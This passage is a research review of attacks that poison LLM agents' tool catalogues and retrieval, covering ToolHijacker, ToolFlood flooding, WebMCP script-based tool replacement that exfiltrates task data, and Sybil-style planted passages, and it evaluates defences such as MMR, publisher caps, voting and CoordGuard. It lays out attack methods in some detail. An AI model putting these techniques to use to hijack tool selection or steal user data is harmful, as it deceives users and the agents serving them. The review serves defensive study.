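A more capable model won't necessarily resist these attacks better. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on real, working tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting agents to tools. The attacks included look-alike names and promotional descriptions. Stronger models were more vulnerable, which the researchers attribute to their skill at calling tools and following instructions. But that result combines 12 kinds of attack, some of which depend on the model following instructions, so it may not hold for promotional descriptions alone.

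### One entry that gets in and wins

In the tests by Sneh and colleagues and by Wang, the promoted tool was already among the candidates. An attacker who adds a new tool to a large catalogue must first get it retrieved as a candidate. Shi, Yuan and colleagues designed ToolHijacker to get a tool both retrieved and selected using a single catalogue entry. They described it in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) and presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2026.

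Like a PoisonedRAG document, a ToolHijacker description has two parts. One resembles the requests the attacker expects, and the other gets the model to pick the tool. The attacker can't see the real queries, catalogue, retriever or model, so they prepare the description using substitutes for all of them.

Testing the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o showed why the attack needs both. The retrieval part alone always got the tool into the top five, but GPT-4o picked it only 5% of the time. The persuasive part alone got the tool into the top five in 65% of cases, and GPT-4o picked it in 63%. With both parts, the tool reached the top five every time, and GPT-4o picked it 99% of the time.

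Shi and colleagues added one malicious entry to 9,650 legitimate ones from ToolBench, a collection of real software tools from an online marketplace. The entry reached the retriever's top five results for 95% to 97% of queries, depending on the version of the attack, and GPT-4o picked it for about 85%. Across eight models, all now old, the attack succeeded 70% to 96% of the time. Simpler attacks that only inserted an instruction to pick the tool succeeded at most 32% of the time with GPT-4o, largely because the retriever rarely returned the entry.

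If one malicious entry takes one of five places, four legitimate tools still reach the model. A model that ignored the persuasion could use one of those four, so a better chooser could recover most of the loss.

### Filling every place

Jawad and Brunel designed ToolFlood, an attack that hides legitimate tools from an agent. The attacker can publish up to a few hundred entries and controls only their metadata, such as names and descriptions. The attacker has never seen the legitimate tools and can't use the target's retriever or observe its results, but has a sample of likely queries for one kind of task and a different embedding model to practise on. If the entries come from accounts made to look unconnected, this is also a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent ones.

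Let *D(q)* be the number of attacker's tools among the *k* that the retriever returns for query *q*. Top-k domination means that

*D(q)* = *k*

As with planted documents, the attacker dominates a query when their *k*-th best entry scores higher than the best legitimate one. The domination rate is the share of test queries that the attacker dominates. Attack success is the share of test queries for which the agent calls one of the attacker's tools.

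An entry close to several queries can take a place in several candidate sets, so the attacker may not need to write *k* separate entries for every query. In this invented example, *k* is 2, the numbers are cosine similarities, and A, B and C are the attacker's entries.

| Entry | "Reserve restaurant table" | "Find somewhere quiet for dinner" | "Book a meal for four" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best legitimate tool | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
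| A | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

For the first query, A and C beat 0.80 and take both places. A and B take both places for the second query, and B and C do for the third. Three entries therefore dominate all three queries, whereas using two separate entries for each query would require six. Without C, the attacker would dominate only the second query, and the best legitimate tool would take one of the two places for the first and third.

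A real attacker can't see the top row of this table, so ToolFlood counts a query as covered by an entry if the two are close enough in the practice embedding model. A language model writes a large pool of possible entries, each meant to suit a group of queries. A program then repeatedly picks the entry from this pool that covers the most queries, counting only queries that fewer than *k* of the chosen entries already cover.

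The number of entries the attacker needs depends on how "close enough" is defined. In one set of tests, the attacker used 282 entries at the strictest setting and dominated 94% of queries, compared with 16 entries and 14% of queries at the loosest.

### How well flooding works

Jawad and Brunel's version of ToolBench had 11,759 legitimate tools. They chose ten kinds of task, including route planning and text messaging, and gave the attacker 100 sample queries for each. They tested the attack on 50 other queries per task, with a retriever that returned five tools. ToolFlood used 145 entries on average, about 1.2% of the catalogue's size.

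| Attack on ToolBench | Entries added | Domination | Success across three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flooding | 200 | 0% | 0.2–1% |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted to tools | 100 | 82% | 91–92% |
| ToolFlood | 145 | 91% | 95–96% |

The three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini) had similar results, as one would expect when they usually had only the attacker's tools to choose from.

Random flooding failed because its entries weren't close to the test queries. Even on MetaTool, a much smaller catalogue of 199 tools, adding 200 random entries doubled the catalogue but dominated only 1.6% of queries. A registry that monitors only for sudden growth could therefore miss a small, targeted attack while reacting to a harmless surge.

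The 1.2% figure is the average for one kind of task. Flooding all ten kinds would take roughly 1,450 entries, or 12% of the catalogue, unless some entries worked for more than one. An attacker who wants to take over restaurant bookings doesn't need to flood the weather tools as well, but hiding most of a large registry would take much more work.

ToolFlood's advantage over the adapted PoisonedRAG is also smaller than it appears in the table, because ToolFlood used 45 more entries. ToolFlood still did better when both attacks had the same number. With five entries each, ToolFlood dominated 31% of queries and PoisonedRAG 15%. With 25 each, they dominated 81% and 72%.

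Other results in the paper are less consistent. Domination was 82% and 86% in two further ToolBench tests with about 145 entries, compared with 91%. With 30 entries, it was 84% to 88% in one set of tests but averaged only about 41% in a breakdown by task. Jawad and Brunel don't explain the difference. In the breakdown, domination ranged from 16% for financial questions to 72% for air quality. Tasks whose queries were further from any legitimate tool tended to be easier to flood, though ten tasks are too few to be confident about that.

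The attack also worked well on retrievers that the attacker hadn't used to build the entries. Jawad and Brunel built 30 entries using either a small, freely available embedding model or a large one from OpenAI, then tested them on three retrievers, including one trained specifically to find tools. The entries dominated 69% to 87% of queries and succeeded on 89% to 96%. Entries built with the small model worked at least as well as those built with the large one, so keeping a retriever's details secret may give little protection.

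Rewording the query, as an agent might when it searches again, didn't help much either. When the researchers paraphrased, lengthened or shortened the test queries, the attack's success rate stayed within two percentage points of the original 84.6%. Domination fell more, from 89% to 78%, when they cut queries to eight words.

A larger candidate set offered some protection. When the attacker had prepared for five places but the retriever returned ten, domination fell from 82% to 52%. Success fell less, from 92% to 80%, because the agent often picked a malicious tool even when a legitimate one was available.

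Two attacks with similar success rates can differ in how often they leave the agent no legitimate tool to choose. On MetaTool with ten entries and GPT-4o, the Attractive Metadata Attack, which makes tool descriptions more appealing, succeeded on 76.6% of queries and ToolFlood on 77.2%. But the Attractive Metadata Attack dominated 45% of queries, meaning that no legitimate tool was available, while ToolFlood dominated 76%. A better model would therefore have had more chances to recover from the Attractive Metadata Attack, though the legitimate tools still available may not have suited the task.

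### When the agent declines to call a tool

Jawad and Brunel initially reason that attack success must be at least as high as domination. If all five tools belong to the attacker, any tool the agent picks does too, and the agent may also pick the attacker's tool from a mixed set. But an agent can decline to call any tool, and they count that as a failed attack. Success is therefore

P(dominated and the agent calls a tool) + P(not dominated and the agent calls the attacker's tool)

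The first term can be smaller than the domination rate. With 30 entries on MetaTool, ToolFlood dominated 90.2% of queries but succeeded on only 87.8% with GPT-4o, so the agent must have declined on at least 2.4% of queries even though the attacker's entries filled every place. The gap was wider on ToolBench with 100 entries, where ToolFlood dominated 89.4% of queries and succeeded on 84.8%. GPT-4o declined on 7.0% of those queries, up from 2.0% before the attack. Jawad and Brunel acknowledge in an appendix that their inequality holds only if the agent doesn't decline.

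They add that declining doesn't help the user, because the legitimate tools are still hidden and the task still fails. That is true of the tools they tested, which did nothing. But if a tool would steal the user's data, declining prevents the theft. It is unclear how often a current model would decline, since the rate varied greatly between models in Xiao and Yu's tests.

### Replacing a tool on a web page

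An attacker can also interfere after the user has started the agent. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to a visiting agent, so the agent can, for example, call a checkout tool instead of clicking through the page. The agent chooses from the page's current list of tools, which scripts on the page can change. In *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls one of those scripts, such as advertising code from another company. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called the malicious tool and data from the task reached the attacker's server.

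In one experiment, the script removed a legitimate tool and registered a malicious one under the same name. The timing made all the difference.

| When the script replaced the tool | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Before the agent started | 100% |
| After the agent read the tool list, before it chose a tool | 0% |
| After the agent chose a tool, before the call ran | 0% |
| After the first call | 0% |

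An agent can still be attacked after it has read a clean list of tools. In the paper's main experiment, the script waited for a certain condition during the task before replacing the tool, and the attack succeeded in 94% of runs on average. Lee and colleagues say the replacement has to come before the first call, but two of the failed replacements in the table also came before it. Whether a replacement works may depend on when the agent's software rereads the list, but the paper doesn't settle this.

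The script could also register the malicious tool before the website registered the real one, since the first tool registered under a name kept it. This attack succeeded every time with three newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two older ones (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The newer models did somewhat better when the attacker left the legitimate tools in place and added a malicious one described as a required step. That attack succeeded 74% of the time on average with the older models and 59% with the newer ones, including 38% with Claude Opus 4.6.

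Users might notice a replaced tool more easily than an added one. Agents completed only 17% to 18% of tasks after a replacement, compared with 81% when the attacker added a tool with a misleading description. But the completion rates after a replacement were low partly because the researchers' malicious tools disrupted the task. An attacker whose tool returned plausible results could steal data while the task appeared to go well.

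Lee and colleagues tested a defence that ties each tool name to the source that registered it and rejects the same name from any other source. It cut the success rate of both replacement attacks to zero. That rule alone seems unlikely to stop an attacker who registers first, because it would then seem to reject the real tool. The tests used a software imitation of the WebMCP interface, so browsers with built-in support might behave differently.

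### Who can publish a tool?

ToolFlood works only if one party can publish many entries in a catalogue. The official MCP Registry is a public list of MCP servers, the programs that provide tools to agents, and one server can provide several tools. When the registry launched, Model Context Protocol (2025) described it as a starting point where developers supply the information about their own servers and from which marketplaces and companies decide what to pass on to their users.

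The MCP Registry does little checking itself. Publishers must prove that they control the name they publish under, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. According to the registry's documentation, others are responsible for scanning the code, and maintainers can remove spam or malicious servers by hand. The registry's *Moderation Policy* advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation".

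The rules would still cover a crude version of ToolFlood. They prohibit servers that don't work and mass-created servers that disrupt the registry, including the same server submitted under several names. But they allow low-quality servers and servers that do the same thing as others, so someone who published many mediocre but working tools, each slightly different, would be harder to exclude. When the maintainers remove a server, they normally mark it as deleted but leave its description available, so a marketplace that has copied the entry must remove its copy separately.

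An entry in the registry doesn't automatically reach an agent. A marketplace may reject it, and a company may allow only tools its own staff have approved. Jawad and Brunel list four other catalogues they consider open to flooding: Smithery, Glama, mcp.so and OpenAI's GPT Store. They say that by default all four lack identity checks, limits on the number of entries and advance review of content. Their main claims don't cover vetted company catalogues.

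Verified publishers can still lose control of their accounts. Jawad and Brunel cite two incidents at npm, a large registry of JavaScript code. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of more than 500 packages under the packages' real names. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of the TanStack project and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. These versions still carried valid proof of origin.

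Both incidents involved malicious code in packages that people already trusted, which shows that a catalogue can't rely entirely on verifying its publishers. They aren't evidence that flooding happens in practice, because the attackers didn't need to change any search results.

Most documented cases involving retrieval concern web pages, such as the network of promotional articles that Tang and colleagues traced. Jawad and Brunel give no example of anyone flooding a tool catalogue outside an experiment. Such an attack could easily go unreported, because a user whose agent picks a mediocre tool has no reason to suspect that the search left out a better one.

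## Does a more varied candidate set protect the agent?

In a flooded candidate set, the options do much the same thing and belong to the same party, so an obvious response is to make the set more varied. The search can favour options worded differently from those it has already picked, limit how many come from one publisher, or fill places at random. An attacker can get past a wording rule by rewording entries, a publisher limit by opening more accounts, and random selection by adding more entries.

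### Penalising similar options

Maximal marginal relevance, or MMR, is the best-known rule for varying the content of search results. It gives the first place to the entry that is most relevant to the query *q*. For each later place, it picks the entry *d* with the highest value of

λ × Sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) × max Sim(*d*, *s*)

where max Sim(*d*, *s*) is the similarity between *d* and the closest entry *s* already picked. With λ = 1, MMR is the same as ordinary search. Lower values penalise similarity more heavily.

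Suppose λ is 0.5 and an attacker's entry, A1, has taken the first place. Three entries compete for the second.

| Entry | Relevance | Similarity to A1 | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2, the attacker's near-copy of A1 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035 |
| B, an honest entry | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15 |
| A3, the attacker's reworded entry | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.43 − 0.25 = 0.18 |

MMR rejects the copy, but the attacker still wins the place with A3. B would have won it only if A3's similarity to A1 had been above 0.56. MMR therefore forces an attacker to write entries that differ from one another, which is easy with a language model.

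Rewording can also make an attack more persuasive. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave Qwen2.5-72B ten passages per question: six planted ones, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 4.0% of questions when the planted passages were nearly identical and to 22.8% when they made the same claim in different words, perhaps because the reworded passages looked like independent sources. The nearly identical passages were still harmful. With them, the model answered only 16.4% of questions correctly, compared with 19.2% with the reworded passages, and it more often declined to answer or gave some other wrong answer.

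A filter that looked for shared words caught every group of copies but none of the reworded groups. A filter that compared embeddings worked better, but it also flagged some legitimate pairs, because passages on the same topic have similar embeddings. With a similarity threshold of 0.95, it caught 85.8% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 1.8% of legitimate pairs. With a threshold of 0.90, it caught 98.6% of the reworded groups and wrongly flagged 12.1% of legitimate pairs.

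### Tests on poisoned documents

In *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, a 2027 Web Conference paper, Li, Guo and Xu planted three passages per question that supported the same false answer in different words. The five passages retrieved for each question included at least one planted passage for 94.1% of questions and all three for 52.9%. When at least one was retrieved, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time. Adding either MMR or a near-duplicate filter barely helped, with rates between 54.3% and 57.2%. Without an attack, MMR lowered the model's accuracy from 32.8% to 30.7%, while the filter left it unchanged.

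These filters look for redundant text, and the planted passages were worded differently enough to pass. The paper's own defence, CoordGuard, looks for groups of passages that are close to both the question and one another. Another result suggests that keeping only one passage from each group of similar ones would still leave most of the attack's effect in place. Li, Guo and Xu kept the question and the genuine passages fixed and varied only the number of planted ones. The model gave the attacker's answer 6.4% of the time with no planted passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three.

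*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how often at least one of five planted documents, each containing the whole question, reached the top ten. With or without MMR, the rate was 100% on SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, and 91.0% on NFCorpus, a medical collection. This is expected because MMR always keeps the most relevant entry, and a document that repeats the question is likely to be the most relevant.

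MMR repaired a little of the damage to the ranking on SciFact. The attack had lowered nDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality on a scale of 0 to 1, from 0.465 to 0.183, and MMR raised it to 0.234. On NFCorpus, MMR made almost no difference.

MMR did better against a different kind of attack in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The study used 210 controversial questions, and the attacker added true arguments for only one side of each. On average, these planted documents made up 18.9% of the documents on a topic. A language model judged whether each answer supported the proposition (+1), opposed it (−1) or was neutral (0), and the researchers averaged the scores. They compared four ways of choosing five documents, including a fixed quota of two in favour, two against and one neutral.

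| How the system chose five documents | Average stance, attack in favour | Average stance, attack against | Planted documents among the five (in favour / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | +0.373 | −0.325 | 1.74 / 1.42 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 | 1.27 / 1.15 |
| MMR on the top 20 | +0.197 | −0.148 | 1.05 / 0.90 |
| Quota | +0.153 | +0.038 | 1.18 / 0.99 |

MMR let in the fewest planted documents, but when the attacker argued against the proposition, it left the answers more skewed than the quota did. When the attacker argued in favour, the difference between the two was too small to be conclusive. MMR treats two documents that make different arguments as varied, even if they argue for the same side. The quota controls variety in which side the documents take, which is what matters for these questions.

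To apply a quota, the system has to classify each document by the side it takes. The classifier in this study misjudged at least one of the five chosen documents for 23% to 30% of questions. A quota also makes sense only when a question has more than one reasonable answer. If the question asks for the year a bridge opened, reserving places for each answer guarantees a place for a false one.

### Six defences against ToolFlood

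Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against their own attack. They added 100 malicious entries per task to the ToolBench catalogue, the retriever returned five tools, and GPT-4o chose among them.

| Defence | Attack success | Domination |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Prompt Guard, Meta's detector of injected instructions | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Hybrid search | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Removing tools too similar to a higher-ranked one | 83.6% | 74.6% |
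| MMR on the top 50, λ = 0.5 | 74.6% | 40.2% |
| Reputation scores | 68.8% | 56.2% |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4% | 0% |

Prompt Guard made no difference because ToolFlood's entries contain no instructions. Hybrid search did little, probably because the entries' plain descriptions share many words with the queries, although in *Semantic Chameleon* it had stopped an attack optimised only for embeddings. Removing near-duplicates also did little because ToolFlood chooses varied entries to cover different queries.

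MMR more than halved domination but cut attack success by only about ten percentage points. Jawad and Brunel explain that first place still almost always went to a malicious tool, which GPT-4o-mini often picked in the examples they examined. For a question about tracking progress in learning, the attacker's tools held the first four places, and MMR removed three of them but left the one in first place. For a request to schedule language study, the attacker's tools held all five places before MMR and four afterwards. MMR worked on a question about disposable email addresses. It removed the only malicious tool there, but also two legitimate ones that seemed suited to the job.

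Attack success would have been much lower if the agent had always picked a legitimate tool when MMR's results included one. It would have been at most 40.2%, the share of queries on which the attacker's tools still filled every place in the results.

The reputation defence ranks tools by

0.7 × similarity to the query + 0.3 × reputation

Legitimate tools had a reputation of 1 and the attacker's had 0.3, so a malicious tool needed a similarity score at least 0.3 higher to outrank a legitimate one. ToolFlood still dominated 56.2% of queries. The test also favoured the defence by giving malicious tools lower reputations from the start. In a real catalogue, a new legitimate tool might have no better reputation than a new malicious one.

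The publisher cap worked best, limiting the attacker to at most two of the five places. With two malicious tools in the set, an agent picking at random would choose one 40% of the time. GPT-4o chose one for 41.4% of queries, so it was no better than chance at avoiding them. But because the other places went to legitimate tools, an agent that chose better could now lower that rate.

### How many accounts does it take to beat a cap?

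The attacker in that test published everything from one account. If the candidate set has *k* places and each publisher can have at most *c* of them, an attacker needs at least *k*/*c* accounts, rounded up, to fill the set. With five places and a cap of two, three accounts are enough. A cap of one would raise the number to five, but it would also hide some useful tools whenever an honest publisher had more than one.

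An attacker needs at least three accounts to dominate a single query. To dominate many queries, the attacker must also divide the entries among accounts so that the best matches for each query don't all come from the same one. That might take some planning or a few extra accounts, but neither is much of an obstacle if accounts are free. Jawad and Brunel conclude that caps work only when publishers' identities are costly to fake.

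Caps and identity checks cover each other's weaknesses. A verified publisher can still flood a catalogue without a cap, because the retriever selects entries by their text alone. With a cap, an attacker who hijacks one trusted publisher can't fill the candidate set, unless that publisher is exempt from the cap.

The Tor network, which hides internet users' locations by passing their traffic through volunteer-run relays, limits how many relays can share an internet address. According to sources listed in *Identity Amortization* (2026), Tor raised the limit to four in February 2023 and to eight at the end of June that year. One operator put the price of an address at €50 to €55. For an attacker who had to buy addresses, the second change would have cut the cost per relay from about €13 to less than €7. Loosening a cap for the convenience of honest participants can therefore also make an attack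 cheaper.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises an older result by Douceur that nothing can prevent Sybil attacks without a central authority to vouch for identities, except under unrealistic assumptions. A tool registry usually has an operator that could act as this authority, so the main question for registries is whether the operator can afford to verify identities and is willing to do it.

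Reputation scores still require reliable identities. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system, meaning one that treats all accounts alike, can be proof against Sybil attacks, roughly because fake accounts can vouch for one another. Some systems that measure trust from the viewpoint of particular accounts do resist such attacks. Friedman and Resnick studied systems where people can change names freely, which forces other participants to distrust every newcomer, including honest ones. They showed that giving each person a free pseudonym that can't be replaced avoids this problem, because nobody can escape a bad record by starting again.

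Publishers with separate accounts may not be independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) points out that people who want to look independent can hide or falsify where their material came from, and that documents can share a source nobody recorded. The Chinese promotional network that Tang and colleagues traced had 1,985 accounts, so a cap of two results per account would hardly have restricted it. A cap per client might have, but only once someone had identified which accounts were promoting the same client.

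### Choosing at random

Shuffling the candidate set can increase inequality, even though it gives every option in the set an equal chance of coming first. *Random Isn't Always Fair* (Bower, Lum and colleagues, 2022), a study from Twitter, shows this with an example in which ten users each receive four candidates from a pool of ten producers, A to J, and look only at the first. J is in all ten candidate sets but usually ranks last. With the normal ranking, every producer gets exactly one view. With random ordering, J has a one-in-four chance of being seen by each user and gets 2.5 views on average, while six other producers drop to 0.75.

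Random ordering favors options that appear in many candidate sets, which helps an attacker who floods those sets with malicious options. If the attacker holds *m* of the *k* places, an agent that picks at random chooses a malicious option with probability *m*/*k*. This reaches 100% under top-*k* domination, when the attacker holds all *k* places.

Bower and colleagues also ran a simulation in which ten of 1,000 items appeared in candidate sets unusually often. With random ordering, the most-viewed 1% of items received more than 20% of views. Giving more weight to items that appeared in few candidate sets cut that share to as little as 2%. The researchers warn, however, that if the candidate sets are very unequal, fixing the problem may require changing the sets themselves.

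Drawing at random from a larger pool makes it very unlikely that an attacker fills the whole candidate set. Suppose an attacker's five entries hold the top five places and the next 15 tools are legitimate. If the system draws five tools at random from these 20, the chance that all five are malicious is 1 in 15,504, but the chance that at least one is malicious is still 81%. The best legitimate tool, which the attack would otherwise have hidden, reaches the agent 25% of the time. Its chance is also 25% when nobody is attacking, whereas an ordinary search would then always return it.

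The attacker can respond by filling more of the pool. In Jawad and Brunel's tests, the attacker needed about 145 entries to dominate 82% of queries when the retriever returned five tools, and 311 when it returned ten. Drawing from a larger pool therefore means an attack needs more entries, but an attacker who can publish hundreds of them may still succeed.

Yang and colleagues recently tested random selection under an attack and found that it gave weak protection. Drawing five documents from the top 20 removed about 12% of the skew when the attacker argued in favour and 28% when the attacker argued against. Planted documents also ranked below the top five, so a random draw often replaced one planted document with another.

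### What variety costs when nobody is attacking

Most searches aren't under attack, so even a small loss of relevance could outweigh the benefit of a defence. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), MMR made the results for 50 expert queries about 24% more varied but lowered ranking quality by 20% to 25%. The effect on final answers can be smaller. *Lost at the End* (2026), which tested questions about images, found no clear difference between MMR and ordinary search at any of three settings.

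*Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) explains some of this disagreement. The researchers found that diversifying the results helped when the pool was repetitive and the question needed several pieces of evidence. When the pool contained few near-duplicates, it made the results less relevant and the answers worse. One of their questions needed Wikipedia's articles on the 1925 Birthday Honours and George V. Ordinary search returned the honours lists for five different years but not George V's article. MMR replaced the extra lists with pages such as those on Edward VII and George Champagne, but also missed George V's. The researchers' own, gentler method found both articles.

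They recommend diversifying only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question requires, so never when one document is enough. A tool search that followed this rule would not diversify the results for an agent that needs only one tool, however thoroughly an attacker had flooded them. A system that uses variety for security would have to diversify in cases where this rule does not.

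Quotas can do less harm to answer quality on the questions they suit. In tests without an attack, Yang and colleagues combined their quota with an instruction to the model to avoid bias, and an automatic rating of how well answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5. Accuracy ratings hardly changed.

A publisher cap should also do little harm in most searches, because it changes the results only when one publisher has more than two of the top places. It would do more harm in a catalogue where a few large companies supply most of the good tools. Jawad and Brunel report how their defences performed under attack but not how often a cap or a reputation score would remove the right tool from an ordinary search.

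## Can poisoned candidates be filtered out or outvoted?

A system can also try to limit the harm from malicious candidates that are already among its options. Most of these defences come from research on documents and are applied after retrieval. Some choose the answer by a vote among the documents, which works only if legitimate documents outnumber planted ones. Others delete suspicious documents before the model reads the rest, which requires planted documents to look different from legitimate ones. Attackers can prevent either condition from holding.

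### Letting each document vote

A RAG system normally puts all the retrieved documents into one prompt, so a single planted document can sway the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which has the model answer the question from each document separately and then combines the answers. A planted document can then change only one of these separate answers.

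For a multiple-choice question, RobustRAG takes a majority vote, and some of the results are provably safe. Suppose the retriever returns ten documents and the attacker can plant two. These push out the two lowest-ranked honest documents, so the eight best honest ones always remain. If five of the eight give Everest as the highest mountain, two give K2 and one gives no answer, Everest leads by three votes. The attacker can add only two votes to K2, which still loses by five to four. In general, the answer can't change if

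votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > number of planted documents

where the votes come only from the honest documents that are sure to remain. This holds whatever the planted documents contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

Written answers are harder to count because two can mean the same thing in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer from the remaining keywords, without the documents.

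Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten Google results per question, one of them planted. With the Mistral 7B model, they could guarantee a correct answer to 71% of multiple-choice questions. For questions with short written answers, the guaranteed share was 26% to 38%, depending on the model and question set. These are worst-case figures, and actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without the defence. The models are now old, but the guarantee's logic doesn't depend on the model.

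The guarantee weakens as the attacker plants more documents and disappears when five of the ten are planted. Xiang and colleagues add that only useful honest documents count towards the majority, since an off-topic one can't support the right answer. They suggest that stopping an attacker who can plant many documents will also require defences at the retrieval stage.

### Keeping the largest set that agrees

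*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each document, but uses the answers to decide which documents to keep. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The method then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, and gives the full text of that set to the first model. It settles ties by search rank. In one of the paper's examples, two of five documents are corrupt, and the largest consistent sets are documents 1, 2 and 3 and documents 1, 2 and 5. The method keeps the first set because document 3 ranks above document 5.

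Full documents preserve more detail than keywords, which matters for long answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten documents, an automatic judge gave ReliabilityRAG, which uses full documents, 80 points out of 100 with no attack and 78 to 79 when one document contained an injected instruction. RobustRAG, which uses keywords, scored 60 to 61 with or without the attack. An undefended system fell from 81 to 10 when the document with the injected instruction came last.

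Shen and colleagues prove that if at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes, the chance of keeping a planted document falls towards zero as the number of documents grows. With a perfect checker, the method works as long as fewer than half of the documents are corrupt.

Relying on rank is more debatable. Shen and colleagues argue that a planted page is more likely to rank low because search engines have resisted manipulation for decades. Xiang and colleagues chose not to rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues may well be right about the web. But in a tool catalogue that ranks entries only by similarity to the query, an attack like ToolFlood usually takes first place, so settling ties by rank would help the attacker.

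### A tiny share of the corpus, most of the candidate set

Both guarantees depend on the attacker's share of the candidate set, which can be far larger than their share of the corpus. Three planted passages in a collection of 2.7 million are about one in 900,000, but if all three reach a candidate set of five, they make up 60% of it.

In tests by Li, Guo and Xu, all three planted passages reached the top five for 52.9% of questions, and at least one did for 94.1%. The researchers also tested voting with the same small model and grouped the results by how many planted passages had reached the top five.

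| Planted passages among the five | Attack success against voting |
|---|---|
| One | 22.8% |
| Two | 51.9% |
| Three | 59.1% |

With three planted passages, voting gave no visible protection compared with an undefended system, against which the attack succeeded 57.6% of the time overall. Two planted passages can also win without being a majority. If one of the other three passages gives the right answer and the remaining two are irrelevant, the attacker wins by two votes to one.

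These figures apply to both RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG. The two methods made identical choices because, with short answers, the largest set of documents that don't contradict one another is the largest group giving the same answer. The results don't contradict either guarantee, because both hold only when there are also enough useful honest passages that agree with one another, and the honest passages in a candidate set can be irrelevant or inconsistent.

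The 94.1% figure is partly due to the researchers putting the planted passages straight into a pool of about 50 candidates, which the retriever then re-ranked. When they instead added the passages to the corpus, so that a keyword search had to find them first, at least one reached the top five in 76.6% of cases and all three did in 19.9%. When at least one reached the top five, the attack still succeeded 41.7% of the time against voting and 51.3% without a defence.

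### Removing the group that agrees most

Li, Guo and Xu's defence, CoordGuard, treats close agreement between passages as a warning sign. Planted passages must be relevant enough for the retriever to return them and must support the same answer, so they tend to cluster tightly around the question. CoordGuard looks for this cluster using only embeddings.

It first gives each pair of passages a weighted similarity:

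weighted similarity = similarity of the two passages × the lower of their relevance scores

Taking the lower of the two passages' relevance scores means a pair counts for little unless both are relevant. In this invented example, three planted passages each have a relevance of 0.9, and two honest passages, H1 and H2, have 0.8 and 0.7.

| Pair | Similarity | Lower relevance | Weighted similarity |
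|---|---|---|---|
| Two planted passages (3 pairs) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| A planted passage and H1 (3 pairs) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| A planted passage and H2 (3 pairs) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| H1 and H2 (1 pair) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

CoordGuard next links pairs of passages that are unusually similar for this question. The median of the ten weighted similarities is 0.48, and their median distance from it is 0.13. CoordGuard adds these two numbers and links any pair whose similarity is above the total, 0.61. Only pairs of planted passages qualify, so the three planted passages form a group.

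Each group then gets a score:

score = average similarity × average relevance × log(1 + number of passages)

The planted group scores 0.9 × 0.9 × log 4, or about 1.12. CoordGuard removes the group with the highest score, and the model answers from H1 and H2.

CoordGuard has two modes. One always removes the top group if there is one. The other removes it only if its score exceeds a threshold, which the developer sets using searches that nobody has attacked. In the table, attack success covers only questions where at least one planted passage reached the top five.

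| Defence | Accuracy with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8% | 57.6% |
| Voting | 21.6% | 51.2% |
| CoordGuard, always removes (e5 embeddings) | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| CoordGuard, always removes (Contriever embeddings) | 25.4% | 21.1% |
| CoordGuard, threshold (Contriever embeddings) | 31.5% | 33.1% |

In its strongest form, which always removes the top group, CoordGuard cuts attack success by more than two thirds but also loses about two fifths of the correct answers the system would have given with no attack. When there is an attack, it raises accuracy only from 15.8% to 20.0%. On accuracy alone, this form would be worth using only if more than about three quarters of searches were under attack. For the threshold version, the break-even point is about a fifth. A developer might still accept the loss where the attacker's particular answer would be dangerous, as with a medical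 dose. The loss also varies with the questions. On HotpotQA, always removing the group lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points and cut attack success from 73.5% to 30.9%.

### Honest sources also agree

Three accurate reports of the same event could have embeddings that look just like those of the three planted passages in the example, and CoordGuard would remove them. In always-remove mode, CoordGuard deleted at least one passage for 92% of poisoned questions and 90% of ordinary ones, and removed about half of the passages on average. When this lowered accuracy on ordinary Natural Questions searches, the deleted group contained the only supporting passages 80% of the time.

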